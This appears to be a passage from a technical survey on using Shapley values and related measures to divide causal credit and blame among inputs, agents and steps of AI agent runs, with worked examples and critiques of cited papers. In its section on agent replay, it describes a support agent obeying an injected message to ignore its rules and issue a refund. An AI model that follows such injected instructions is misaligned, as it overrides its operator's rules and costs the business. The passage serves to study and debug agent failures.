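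If we divide the cook's mistake into k parts that are all necessary, the socket gets k/(k + 1). If each part would have been enough alone, like k burners left on, the socket gets 1/(k + 1). With nine parts, the socket's share is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. All these divisions satisfy the axioms, because the axioms relate players within one game and don't require two descriptions of the same event to give the same shares.

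Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with conditional Shapley values when a dataset includes the same input twice. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 only if two independent inputs are both 1, and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, each input has a Shapley value of 3/8. If the data also contain an exact copy of the second input, the first input's value becomes 5/12 and the two copies get 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total. They point out that if one copy is a sensitive attribute and the other is not, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results.

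With asymmetric Shapley values, a copy known to be an effect of the original gets nothing, and the other shares don't change. Another solution is the Owen value, which keeps the members of a group together in every order. If the cook's two actions form a group, they get 1/4 each and the socket still gets 1/2. Someone still has to decide which causes belong together, and parties disputing blame have opposing interests in that decision.

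### Effects that disappear in the average

A cause can also get a share of zero when it has a substantial effect. Lee and colleagues construct an example with linear equations:

X2 = γ·X1 + U2
Y = α·X1 + β·X2 + U3

All noise terms average 0. The direct effect of X1 on Y is α per unit, and its total effect, including the effect through X2, is α + βγ. The counterfactual Shapley value averages the two:

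$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(\alpha+\beta\gamma)x_1+\tfrac12\alpha x_1=\frac{2\alpha+\beta\gamma}{2}\,x_1.$$

This is zero whenever α = −βγ/2. Suppose a cup of coffee directly raises the next day's alertness by 1 but also takes away an hour of sleep, and each lost hour lowers alertness by 2, so α = 1, β = −2 and γ = 1. The coffee's direct effect is +1 and its total effect is −1, so its share is 0. The lost hour of sleep, which the coffee caused, gets the entire −1.

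Lee and colleagues propose reporting the variance of a cause's contributions along with their average. With no coffee and no lost sleep as the baseline, the coffee's contributions are −1 and +1. Their average is 0, but their variance is 1, which shows that the coffee had an effect. Lee and colleagues prove that the average and variance are both 0 only if the cause made no difference in any comparison that could occur.

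The variance doesn't show whether any effects cancelled, or which ones. Each key of the safe contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, which gives a variance of 1/4 without any cancellation. For the coffee, reporting the direct and indirect effects separately would be more informative. Exact cancellation is very rare, as Lee and colleagues note, but a share close to zero can be just as misleading.

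Averaging can also give the same shares to causes that combine in different ways. Kumar and colleagues discuss a beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. They cite philosophical work suggesting that people prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. If all three conditions are present, with their absence as the baseline, the temperature ranks first with 2/3 and the mutations get 1/6 each. The faulty socket also got 2/3 and the cook's two actions 1/6 each, although the socket was sufficient but not necessary, while the temperature was necessary but not sufficient.

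### Credit for irrelevant inputs

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values can mislead people about which inputs matter. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that an irrelevant input can get a larger share than a relevant one, and that a relevant input can get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

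One of their classifiers has three inputs, each 0 or 1. It predicts class 1 whenever x1 is 1. Otherwise, it predicts class 3 if x3 is 1, class 2 if only x2 is 1, and class 0 if all three are 0. For the input (1, 0, 0), the value of x1 guarantees class 1, so x2 and x3 are irrelevant. But if all inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are −1/24 for x1, −4/24 for x2 and −7/24 for x3, which wrongly gives the irrelevant inputs more weight than x1.

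This result depends on treating class labels as numbers. If we instead explain whether the prediction is class 1, x1 gets the whole 1/2 and the others get 0. A later paper, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), acknowledges that critics could object to numerical classes and suspect that the early examples were rare.

Irrelevant inputs can get credit even when the classes are not numerical. Suppose either rain or a sprinkler makes the grass wet, each is present half the time, and today it is raining and the sprinkler is off. The rain guarantees wet grass, so the sprinkler is irrelevant, yet the Shapley values are 3/8 for the rain and −1/8 for the sprinkler.

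One could reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. The sprinkler being off made wet grass less likely than usual, and it would have mattered if the rain had stopped. Even under the admissibility property of Lee and colleagues, the sprinkler can get a share for this reason. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply but maintain that irrelevant inputs should get nothing. In support, they prove that the smallest set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant input. Getting dry grass today would require stopping the rain but not changing the sprinkler.

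*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still cites Shapley values as a prime example of an explanation method that provably lacks rigour. But their earlier paper, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), traces the problem to the value functions in use and proposes conditions that a better one should meet. For instance, v(S) could be 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Shapley's unchanged formula then gives the rain 1 and the sprinkler 0.

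## Dividing blame among agents

When the players are people or machines that make decisions, their shares can determine who has to pay or which machine needs correcting. The Shapley value is one of several rules for assigning these shares. The best-known alternative in computer science measures how close each agent came to deciding the outcome alone.

### How close a cause is to being decisive

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; first published in 2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one voter's vote became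 decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. A factor that cannot become decisive has a degree of 0.

In the crash with three inputs, no input is decisive at the actual load of 1.8. Setting X3 to 0 lowers the load to 0.9, and then both X1 and X2 are decisive. Setting X1 to 0 makes X3 decisive. Each input therefore needs one other change to become decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
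|---|---|---|
| Safe that needs both keys | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Window that either rock would break | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Vote won 6–5 | 1 for each winning vote | 1/6 for each winning vote |
| Vote won 11–0 | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |
| Crash with inputs X1, X2 and X3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |

The degree of responsibility separates the safe from the window, which the Shapley value could not do. But it gives all three inputs of the crash the same value, even though X3 alone could cause it. The survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) explains that the degree depends on the size of the smallest set of changes, not on how many such sets there are. Two such sets would prevent the crash: setting X1 and X3 to 0, or setting X2 and X3 to 0. The Shapley value reflects the fact that X3 is in both.

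An engineer looking for weak points would probably prefer the degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern suggest it as a measure of fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 for a system's success can stop the system by failing on its own. The degrees can't be used to divide a bill, because they don't add up to a fixed total.

Both measures can fall as the number of wrongdoers rises. Suppose ten assassins fire at once and each shot is fatal. Each assassin has a degree of 1/10 and a Shapley value of 1/10, while a lone assassin would have 1 on both measures. A criminal court would be unlikely to divide guilt for the murder this way. If each of the ten had instead added a tenth of a lethal dose of poison, each would have a degree of 1 but still a Shapley value of 1/10. The Shapley value must fall as more agents in the same position are added, because efficiency requires them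 to share a fixed total. A murderer can therefore lower their share by recruiting accomplices, even though their own act is just as serious.

The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what an agent knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a second measure, the degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability the agent gave each one. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullet had been certain that his rifle held a blank, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

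The degree of blame depends on which beliefs we attribute to the agent. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read about the danger in the medical literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if we use the beliefs the doctor would then have had. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use the agent's actual beliefs, the beliefs the agent should have had, or the beliefs the agent held after the event.

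### What a coalition could have prevented

Agents' knowledge can also enter the value function. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, describe events as a tree of decisions that records who acts when and what each agent knows at that point. The players are the agents, and v(S) is 1 if coalition S had the power to avoid the outcome and 0 if it did not. "Power" can have three meanings:

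- Forward responsibility: at the start, S has a joint plan that avoids the outcome whatever the other agents do.
- Strategic backward responsibility: at some point in the actual course of events, S could still have guaranteed avoiding the outcome, given what its members knew.
- Causal backward responsibility: S would have avoided the outcome by following a different plan while everyone else kept to theirs, whether or not S knew this.

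In one example, a prisoner dies if guard 2 fires a gun that guard 1 has loaded, or if guard 3 fires a gun that already contains a bullet. Guard 2 doesn't know whether guard 1 has loaded the gun, while guard 3 sees everything. Guard 1 then loads the gun, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3 fires.

| Test | Smallest coalitions that pass | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | {1, 3} and {2, 3} | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
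| Strategic backward | {3} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward, if guard 3 would have fired anyway | {3} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward, if guard 3 fired only because guard 1 had loaded | {1} and {3} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first row has the same shares as the crash, because preventing the crash also required X3 and one of the other two. The last two rows describe identical actions. They differ only in what guard 3 would have done if guard 1 had acted differently, which cannot be determined from a record of the actual events.

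A similar dependence appears in an example about an accident with three victims. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can save one victim, but only the first helps. If the other three would have refused regardless of what the others did, any two of them could have saved the remaining victims by helping, so each of the three gets 1/3 of the blame. If the fourth would have followed the third's example, the third could have saved everyone by helping. The third bystander's share rises to 2/3, and the second and fourth get 1/6 each.

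Baier and colleagues prove that their causal test is the but-for test applied to coalitions. They also link the first two tests. If agents remember their own past, a coalition can guarantee in advance that the outcome will never happen if and only if every course of events that ends in the outcome includes a point where the coalition could knowingly guarantee avoiding it. Checking any one coalition takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, but calculating the shares can still take very long when there are many agents.

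For the firing squad, their causal test gives the marksman with the live bullet a share of 1, while the two tests that consider knowledge give each marksman 1/10. These numbers match the degrees of responsibility and blame, but here each marksman gets 1/10 because only all ten together could be sure of sparing the prisoner. If one marksman had good evidence that he probably had the live bullet, his degree of blame would rise but his Shapley value would stay at 1/10.

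### When the outcome is uncertain

These tests determine whether a coalition could have avoided the outcome for certain. Mu and Najib (2026) use probabilities instead in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They define v(S) as the probability of the outcome if the agents in S keep their actual strategies and all the other agents do whatever makes the outcome least likely.

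In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and will collide unless at least one of them stops. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and if car 2 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.6. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

| Cars that still don't brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
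| Both | 1 |

Car 1 gets ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and car 2 gets 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the probability of a crash would have been 0.12 even if both cars had braked. Car 1 gets more blame because it had the better chance of stopping.

Mu and Najib prove that the shares satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, and that computing them takes memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. They also state that broadening the description of an avoidable outcome cannot lower an agent's share, but the example of the two rocks contradicts this. If the outcome is "Billy throws a rock", Billy's share is 1. If it is "someone throws a rock", Suzy's throw would have been enough too, and Billy's share falls to 1/2. Their argument shows that each coalition's value is at least as high for the broader outcome, but shares depend on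 the differences between coalitions' values, which can shrink even as the values rise.

The paper's claims about combining outcomes fail in a similar way. Suppose two players each show a coin and both show heads. The first player's share is 1/2 for "both show heads" and 0 for "the first shows heads and the second tails". These two outcomes together make up "the first shows heads", so the paper says that the first player's share for it should be their sum, 1/2, but it is 1.

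### Five ways to blame a team

In many jobs, agents make a long series of decisions, and what matters is how well they perform overall rather than whether one event happens. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams of this kind. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that gives its action in every situation, and the team's return J is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. A coalition's value is the return that the team would have gained if the coalition's members had switched to their best joint policy while the others kept theirs:

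$$v(S)=\max_{\pi'_S}J(\pi'_S,\pi_{\text{rest}})-J(\pi).$$

The loss to be divided is v(N), the value of the whole team, which equals the best possible return minus the actual return.

For the two cars, let the return be minus the probability of a crash. Car 1 could have raised the return by 0.8 by braking, car 2 by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. The Shapley values are again 0.64 and 0.24, because this calculation only reverses the orders that Mu and Najib use.

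Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the Shapley value with four other methods.

Under *marginal contribution*, agent i's blame is v({i}), the but-for difference: how much the team would have gained if this agent alone had switched to its best policy.

The *Banzhaf index*, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s as a measure of voting power, averages an agent's contributions over all coalitions of the other agents, weighting each coalition equally. The Shapley value instead gives each coalition size the same total weight.

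*Max-efficient rationality* distributes as much blame as it can without blaming any coalition for more than that coalition could have gained.

*Average participation* is their own method. For each coalition, it divides the coalition's value equally among the members who contribute something to at least one coalition. It then averages the results over all non-empty coalitions.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose three agents control the three inputs of the crash and preventing the crash is worth 1.

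| Method | Blame for X1, X2, X3 | Total, out of 1 | Blame for cars 1 and 2 | Total, out of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 1 | 0.64, 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.64, 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Marginal contribution | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.80, 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | several possible divisions | 0.88 |
| Average participation | 0.12, 0.12, 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.41, 0.28 | 0.69 |

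Marginal contribution assigns no blame for the crash, because no agent could have prevented it alone. For the cars, it assigns total blame greater than the loss. The Banzhaf index equals the Shapley value when there are two agents, but with three or more its total blame can exceed the loss, as it does for the crash.

The next table shows which properties each method has for every team. Rationality means that no coalition gets more blame than it could have gained. Performance monotonicity means that, if the other agents' policies stay the same, an agent never gets more blame for a policy that gives the team an equal or higher return.

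| Property | Shapley | Banzhaf | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |
| Never over-blames in total | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rationality | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Performance monotonicity | no | no | yes | no | weaker form |

The Shapley value violates rationality in the crash, where it gives X3 two-thirds of the blame although that agent could have achieved nothing alone. This violation seems acceptable because it allows someone to be blamed when only a joint effort would have helped. The Shapley value also violates performance monotonicity, which is more troubling if blame is meant to improve behaviour.

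### Why a better action can bring more blame

A small example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, retold here as a story about a leaking pipe, shows how this failure happens. Two workers find the leak, and each can wait, patch it or repair it. If either worker patches it, a full repair becomes impossible and the team's return is 0.9. Otherwise, the return is 2 if at least one worker repairs the pipe and 0 if both wait.

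Suppose both workers wait. Either could have gained the full 2 by repairing the pipe, so v is 2 for each worker alone and for both together. The Shapley value assigns each worker a blame of 1.

Suppose worker 1 patches the pipe while worker 2 still waits. The return rises to 0.9, and the loss falls from 2 to 1.1. But the patch rules out a repair, so worker 2 can no longer reduce the remaining loss and gets no blame. Worker 1 gets all 1.1, which is more than the 1 it got for doing nothing.

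Any method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom must give these numbers in both situations, so the fault is not specific to the Shapley value. No such method can therefore satisfy performance monotonicity.

Marginal contribution avoids the problem, as worker 1's blame falls from 2 to 1.1. But when both workers wait, it assigns a total blame of 4 for a loss of 2. Average participation also lowers worker 1's blame, from 1 to 0.73. However, its guarantee covers only policy changes that leave the same agents able to contribute, and the patch changes which agents can. If the patch were worth only 0.4, worker 1's blame under average participation would rise from 1 to 1.07.

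One could defend the Shapley value here as a description, because after the patch worker 1 is the only person who could have avoided the remaining loss. One could add that the best action still brings the least blame, since a worker who repairs the pipe gets none, but an experiment shows that this doesn't hold in general.

### Tests on simulated teams

In the experiment, one agent steers a figure across a grid of 64 squares towards a goal, and some squares carry heavy penalties. This first agent takes the best action with probability 0.4 and otherwise follows its own policy, which is based on partly wrong estimates of the penalties. A second agent can override any move but incurs a small penalty each time. It chooses the best policy given its belief about how reliable the first agent is. Triantafyllou and colleagues varied this belief.

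The team does best when the second agent's belief about its partner is correct, so performance monotonicity requires that agent's blame to be lowest in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation met this requirement, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, the second agent could have reduced its blame by acting on a false belief. An agent trained to minimise its Shapley blame would therefore have a reason to depart from the team's best policy.

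Another experiment tested whether the methods detect losses that only several agents together could have avoided. At every step, four agents with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 each choose between two levels of a graph. The team earns a reward if the total weight of the agents on the lower level reaches a threshold, but all four always choose the upper level. The thresholds were 1, 7, 9 and 10, which require at least one, two, three and four agents, respectively, to switch levels.

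At the lowest threshold, each of the four agents could have avoided the whole loss alone, so marginal contribution assigned a total of four times the loss. When at least two agents had to change, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality both assigned nothing, while the Banzhaf index assigned too much, 1.25 times the loss with these weights. Average participation assigns the average of the coalitions' values, which equals the whole loss at the lowest threshold but only 1/3, 2/15 and 1/15 of it at the higher ones. Only the Shapley value assigned exactly the loss in every case.

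These simulations were small enough to run on a laptop, and the researchers knew the rules of each environment. They had to find the best policy for every coalition, which would be much harder for a large team in a realistic setting.

### Blame when the policies are uncertain

An investigator usually has to estimate the agents' policies from records of their actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that no agent should get more blame merely because these estimates are uncertain. They call this property Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

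In the simulations, Shapley values calculated from the best estimate of the policies typically blamed an agent too much, and more so as the uncertainty grew. Assuming the best-performing policies that fit the evidence keeps the total blame from exceeding the true loss, but it can still blame one agent too much. Calculating an agent's share for every set of policies that fits the evidence, and assigning the lowest, protects each agent from excess blame. In practice the researchers used a lower bound on this share, which took about 92 seconds in the graph experiment instead of 2.

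With this caution, the total blame assigned shrinks as uncertainty grows. Cautious versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even at fairly low uncertainty. Average participation stayed closest to the values it would have given with full knowledge, while the Shapley value distributed more blame in total. Assigning too little blame is also harmful, because agents who expect a reduced penalty have less reason to behave well.

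The follow-up paper *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) considers one specific outcome instead of a team's average return, and builds on the degree of responsibility. That measure also creates a bad incentive if k includes an agent's own actions. The agent can then lower its degree by making more mistakes, since more of its actions would have to change. The paper's methods prevent this and also count how many causes of the outcome involve the agent.

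The follow-up also changes the definition of a cause to account for why an agent acted as it did. Suppose an assassin poisons someone's coffee only because a bodyguard has already added an antidote. Common definitions make the antidote a cause of the person's survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it. In simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, correcting for such problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The maximum total change was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method.

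### Sharing the cost of damage

Courts face a similar problem when several wrongdoers cause one loss. In many legal systems, each can be liable for the whole loss, so the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that person can claim contributions from the others. This answers the objection about the ten assassins, since a victim's claim against each wrongdoer does not shrink as their number grows. Shares matter only when the wrongdoers later divide the loss among themselves. The economists Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey have modeled this division as a cooperative game and applied the Shapley value.

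Suppose a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, causing $60,000 of harm, and a surgeon's mistake while operating on the leg adds another $40,000. Without the accident there would have been no operation, so the driver's carelessness alone would cause $60,000 of harm, the surgeon's mistake alone would cause none, and the two together cause $100,000. The Shapley value assigns $80,000 to the driver and $20,000 to the surgeon, so the driver pays for all of the first injury and they split the second equally. In a longer chain, where each wrong could happen only because of the earlier ones, the Shapley value splits each new loss equally among everyone who has acted wrongly so far.

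An equal split may seem unfair if the driver was slightly inattentive and the surgeon was drunk. A weighted Shapley value can reflect this difference by dividing each joint effect in proportion to the players' weights. If a court gives the surgeon three times the driver's weight, the surgeon pays $30,000 of the second loss, and the driver pays $70,000 in total. No weights can reduce the driver's payment below $60,000, because the surgeon had no part in the first injury. The value function thus limits what each person can owe, and the court sets the payment within those limits according to its judgement of fault.

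### Contribution, fault and duty

Two agents can behave identically and still differ in what they caused. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window, and Suzy's breaks it just before Billy's would have. If Chockler and Halpern's model includes the order of the hits, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Baier and colleagues give each thrower 1/2, because both made the same decision with the same information. They compare the throwers to two assassins who shoot at the same person, and argue that we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. Criminal law is compatible with both views, since it punishes attempted murder severely but still distinguishes it from murder.

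Fault can lie in a decision that the model leaves out. In the self-driving car example, car 2 got a share of only 0.24 because braking would probably not have stopped it. But suppose its owner could have fitted winter tyres that would always have stopped it, and had a duty to do so. If we include this choice in car 2's strategy, its share rises to 0.6 and car 1's falls to 0.4. With the original value function, an agent can reduce its share by arriving at the junction in worse condition.

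Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a case where the best policy is unlawful. Two drivers collide at an intersection, both travelling below the speed limit. The second driver ignored a stop sign but, by assumption, could not have prevented the collision. The first driver would probably have avoided it by speeding. If the comparison is with the best available policy, the first driver gets all the blame for obeying the speed limit. If the comparison allows only lawful policies, neither driver gets any blame, because no lawful change by either would have prevented the collision. A court could still fine the second driver, since ignoring a stop sign is an offence even when it causes no accident.

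## Attributing failures and rewards to single steps

Someone repairing or training a system often needs to know which single decision mattered, not just which agent followed a bad policy. The players are then the steps of one run. This complicates attribution because changing an early step changes the situation that every later step responds to. If an assistant looks up a different customer, a later step such as "refund order 17" may no longer make sense. Later steps are also partly random, since a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways and the environment can respond differently to the same action. A value function for steps therefore has to specify whether the rest of the run is generated again after a change or stays as it was wherever possible.

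### Resampling a failed run

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) generates the rest of the run anew. The method explains failures of language-model agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as calling a tool, and reads the result. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with an instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision, so fixing that step would not address the cause.

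To test a step, the method restores the conversation up to that point, lets the same model choose again, and runs the agent to the end many times. For the Shapley value, a coalition S is a set of steps held at their actual actions. The model chooses again at all other steps, and v(S) is the resulting probability of failure.

Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the model chooses again.

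| Steps held at their actual actions | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| First only | 0.3 |
| Second only | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Each step's share is ½(0.3 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.3) = 0.455. The shares add up to 0.91 because the agent would have failed 9 per cent of the time anyway. Shah tested the method on an artificial model of this kind with a third, irrelevant step. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about 0 for the third, with a total of 0.909.

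The baseline in this calculation is the agent's own usual behaviour, so a mistake that the agent makes every time gets no blame. If the support agent always obeyed the instruction in the message, every coalition would have a value of 1 and every step would get 0. The Shapley calculation only uses resampling, but Shah's software can also force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or switch to another model, and any of these might reveal such a fault.

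### The point of commitment

Shah also offers a method that tests one step at a time. It keeps everything before the step, resamples the step and everything after it, and measures how far the failure rate falls. In the two-step example, resampling the first step also resamples the second, so the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the second step lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects sum to 1.61, although the total to be explained is only 0.91.

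This double counting can make an irrelevant step look important. If only the second step matters, resampling the first still lowers the failure rate to 0.3, because the second step is then resampled too. The size of an effect therefore doesn't show which step caused the failure. Shah instead picks the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero and calls it the point of commitment. Until then, a new decision could still prevent the failure. In the support example, the point of commitment is the decision to refund.

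The rule can select a step that failed to catch a mistake instead of the step that made it. Suppose a planner answers a question using figures for the wrong year, and a checker approves the answer. If the checker would notice the mistake half the time, resampling the checker prevents the failure in half the runs, so the rule selects the checker. If the planner would repeat the mistake with probability 0.2, the Shapley shares are 0.6 for the planner and 0.3 for the checker.

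### Reusing the record

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) keep as much of the actual run as they can. They aim to improve reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, and working out which actions deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem.

They use the counterfactual Shapley value and base v(S) on the natural total effect, which is the reward in the actual run minus the expected reward if a baseline policy had chosen the actions in S. Their coalitions contain the steps to replace, while Shah's contain the steps to keep. This reversal alone doesn't change the shares, just as switching inputs off instead of on made no difference in the crash example.

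To calculate v(S), they simulate the run again from the start, following these rules at each step:

1. If the step is in S, the baseline policy chooses the action.
2. If the step is not in S and the situation matches the record, the agent repeats its recorded action.
3. If the step is not in S and the situation differs from the record, the agent's own policy chooses a new action.
4. If both the situation and the action match the record, the recorded result and reward occur again. Otherwise, the simulator draws new ones.

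A simulated run can leave the record and later rejoin it by reaching the same situation at the same step.

The fourth rule assumes independence, meaning that what happened after one action in one situation gives no information about the luck that would have followed a different action, or the same action in another situation. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't restrict which environments they can study, because any environment of the standard kind has a model with independent noise that produces the same data. But models that produce the same data can have different counterfactuals, as in the examples of the trader's bet and the coin toss. Assuming independence means choosing one of these models without evidence that it is the true one.

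In the example where the coin has no effect on the trader's return, a different toss would have left the return unchanged, but the simulation draws a new return whenever the coin lands the other way. After a positive return, the coin therefore gets a share of 0.25 instead of 0, and the trader's bet in the other model gets 0.25 instead of 0.5. After a negative return, the coin gets −0.25, so its share is correctly 0 on average but wrong in every single run.

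### Skill and luck

Li and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that first chooses between a game of skill and a game of luck. The agent's last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0 in the game of skill, but has no effect in the game of luck, where chance determines the reward.

To calculate the shares in a two-step version, suppose the agent chooses at random at both steps, the baseline is the same random policy, and the coin toss in the game of luck happens before the last action. In the run to explain, the agent chose skill, made the right last action and won. If the baseline replaces only the first action, the agent still chooses skill half the time, and in those cases it always wins. Otherwise it plays the game of luck and wins half of those games. The expected reward falls from 1 to 0.75, so v is 0.25. Replacing only the last action or both actions lowers the expected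 reward to 0.5, so v is 0.5 in each case.

| Run | Share of first action | Share of last action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, won | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck, won | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck, lost | −0.25 | 0 |

The last action in the game of luck correctly gets 0. Many training methods would give it credit for a win because the win occurred in the same run. Li and colleagues also report that only their method, among those they compared, gives the first action more credit in the skill run than in the luck run. In this small version, that holds only on average over wins and losses, where the first action's share is 0.125 in the skill run and 0 in the luck run. The first action gets 0.25 in a lucky win because playing the game of skill at random instead would have won only half the time.

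### Baseline policies and learning

The baseline policy can be random behaviour, a fixed reference policy or the agent's own current policy. Li and colleagues compared two baselines in a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The best route takes 13 steps. With the random baseline, all the steps got similar credit because each was necessary, though credit declined after the door opened. The second baseline was a policy that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. It already takes the right steps beyond the door, so those steps got almost no credit. The rest of the credit went in equal shares to picking up the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that this policy would not take.

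For training, they use the agent's current policy as the baseline and replace the original rewards with the Shapley shares. Changing the rewards could teach the agent the wrong behaviour, so they offer a proof that the best policy stays the same. By efficiency, the shares in a run add up to its reward minus the reward of a run in which the baseline policy chose every action. If the baseline is a fixed policy, the subtracted reward has the same average whatever the agent learns, so the policy that maximizes the total of the shares also maximizes the original reward.

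The paper makes the same claim when the baseline is the agent's current policy, but this can't be right as stated, because the actual run and the baseline run then have the same expected reward. The expected total of the shares is therefore 0 for every policy, good or bad. The part of the proof about training updates still works. The baseline run uses fresh actions that don't depend on what the agent actually did, so subtracting its reward from the actual run's total doesn't change the average direction of an update based on that total.

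Li and colleagues compared their training algorithm, φ-PPO, with ten others. In a 100-step version of the skill and luck example, several of the others did as well as φ-PPO or better when the rewards had no added noise. When random noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to rewards of 0 or 1, φ-PPO succeeded most often and learned fastest. Reusing the record helps here because most of the noise is the same in the actual and simulated runs, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it.

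A further test had even more noise, and only the first of 100 actions mattered. φ-PPO succeeded in every run, while the standard algorithms REINFORCE and PPO succeeded in about 58 per cent and 5 per cent of runs, respectively.

In another task, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row, and at each one it could instead take a shortcut worth just under half the final reward. Every algorithm started with a record of one perfect run. Only φ-PPO, combined with a memory that replays the runs with the largest shares most often, kept working beyond 10 choices, though it too did worse on the longest chains, because replacing random steps nearly always breaks the chain.

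Each simulated run adds computation. With one simulation per actual run, φ-PPO needed twice as many steps per run but at most a quarter as many runs. In the task with consecutive choices, it used 16 simulations per run and lost its advantage in total computation. The method also requires a simulator that can restart from any situation, and the researchers have not yet tested it on larger benchmarks such as Atari games.

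### Where the two methods disagree

Resampling shows what tends to happen from a step onward, while reusing the record estimates what would have happened in this particular run. Both methods give each step 0.455 in the two-step failure, but they can differ when the environment is random.

Suppose an agent sends a payment through server A or server B, chosen at random. Each server fails with probability 0.1, and this time the agent chose A, which failed. If every replay also resamples whether the server fails, the probability of failure is 0.1 whether or not the choice of A is held fixed. Shah's Shapley value for the choice is therefore 0.

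Under the rules of Li and colleagues, the baseline chooses A again half the time, and the recorded failure occurs again. The other half of the time it chooses B, which fails with probability 0.1. The probability of failure under the baseline is ½·1 + ½·0.1 = 0.55, so the choice gets 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 of the blame.

Neither server is better, so there is no reason to change how the agent chooses, although choosing B would probably have saved this payment. That second conclusion assumes that the servers fail independently. If both had lost a shared power supply, B would have failed too and the choice should get 0, but the simulation would still give it 0.45.

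In Shah's Shapley calculation, a held step keeps its actual action whatever happened before it, so the agent could refund order 17 after looking up order 18. This combination is as unrealistic as those the marginal Shapley value can create. Li and colleagues avoid such combinations by letting the agent choose again when the situation has changed.

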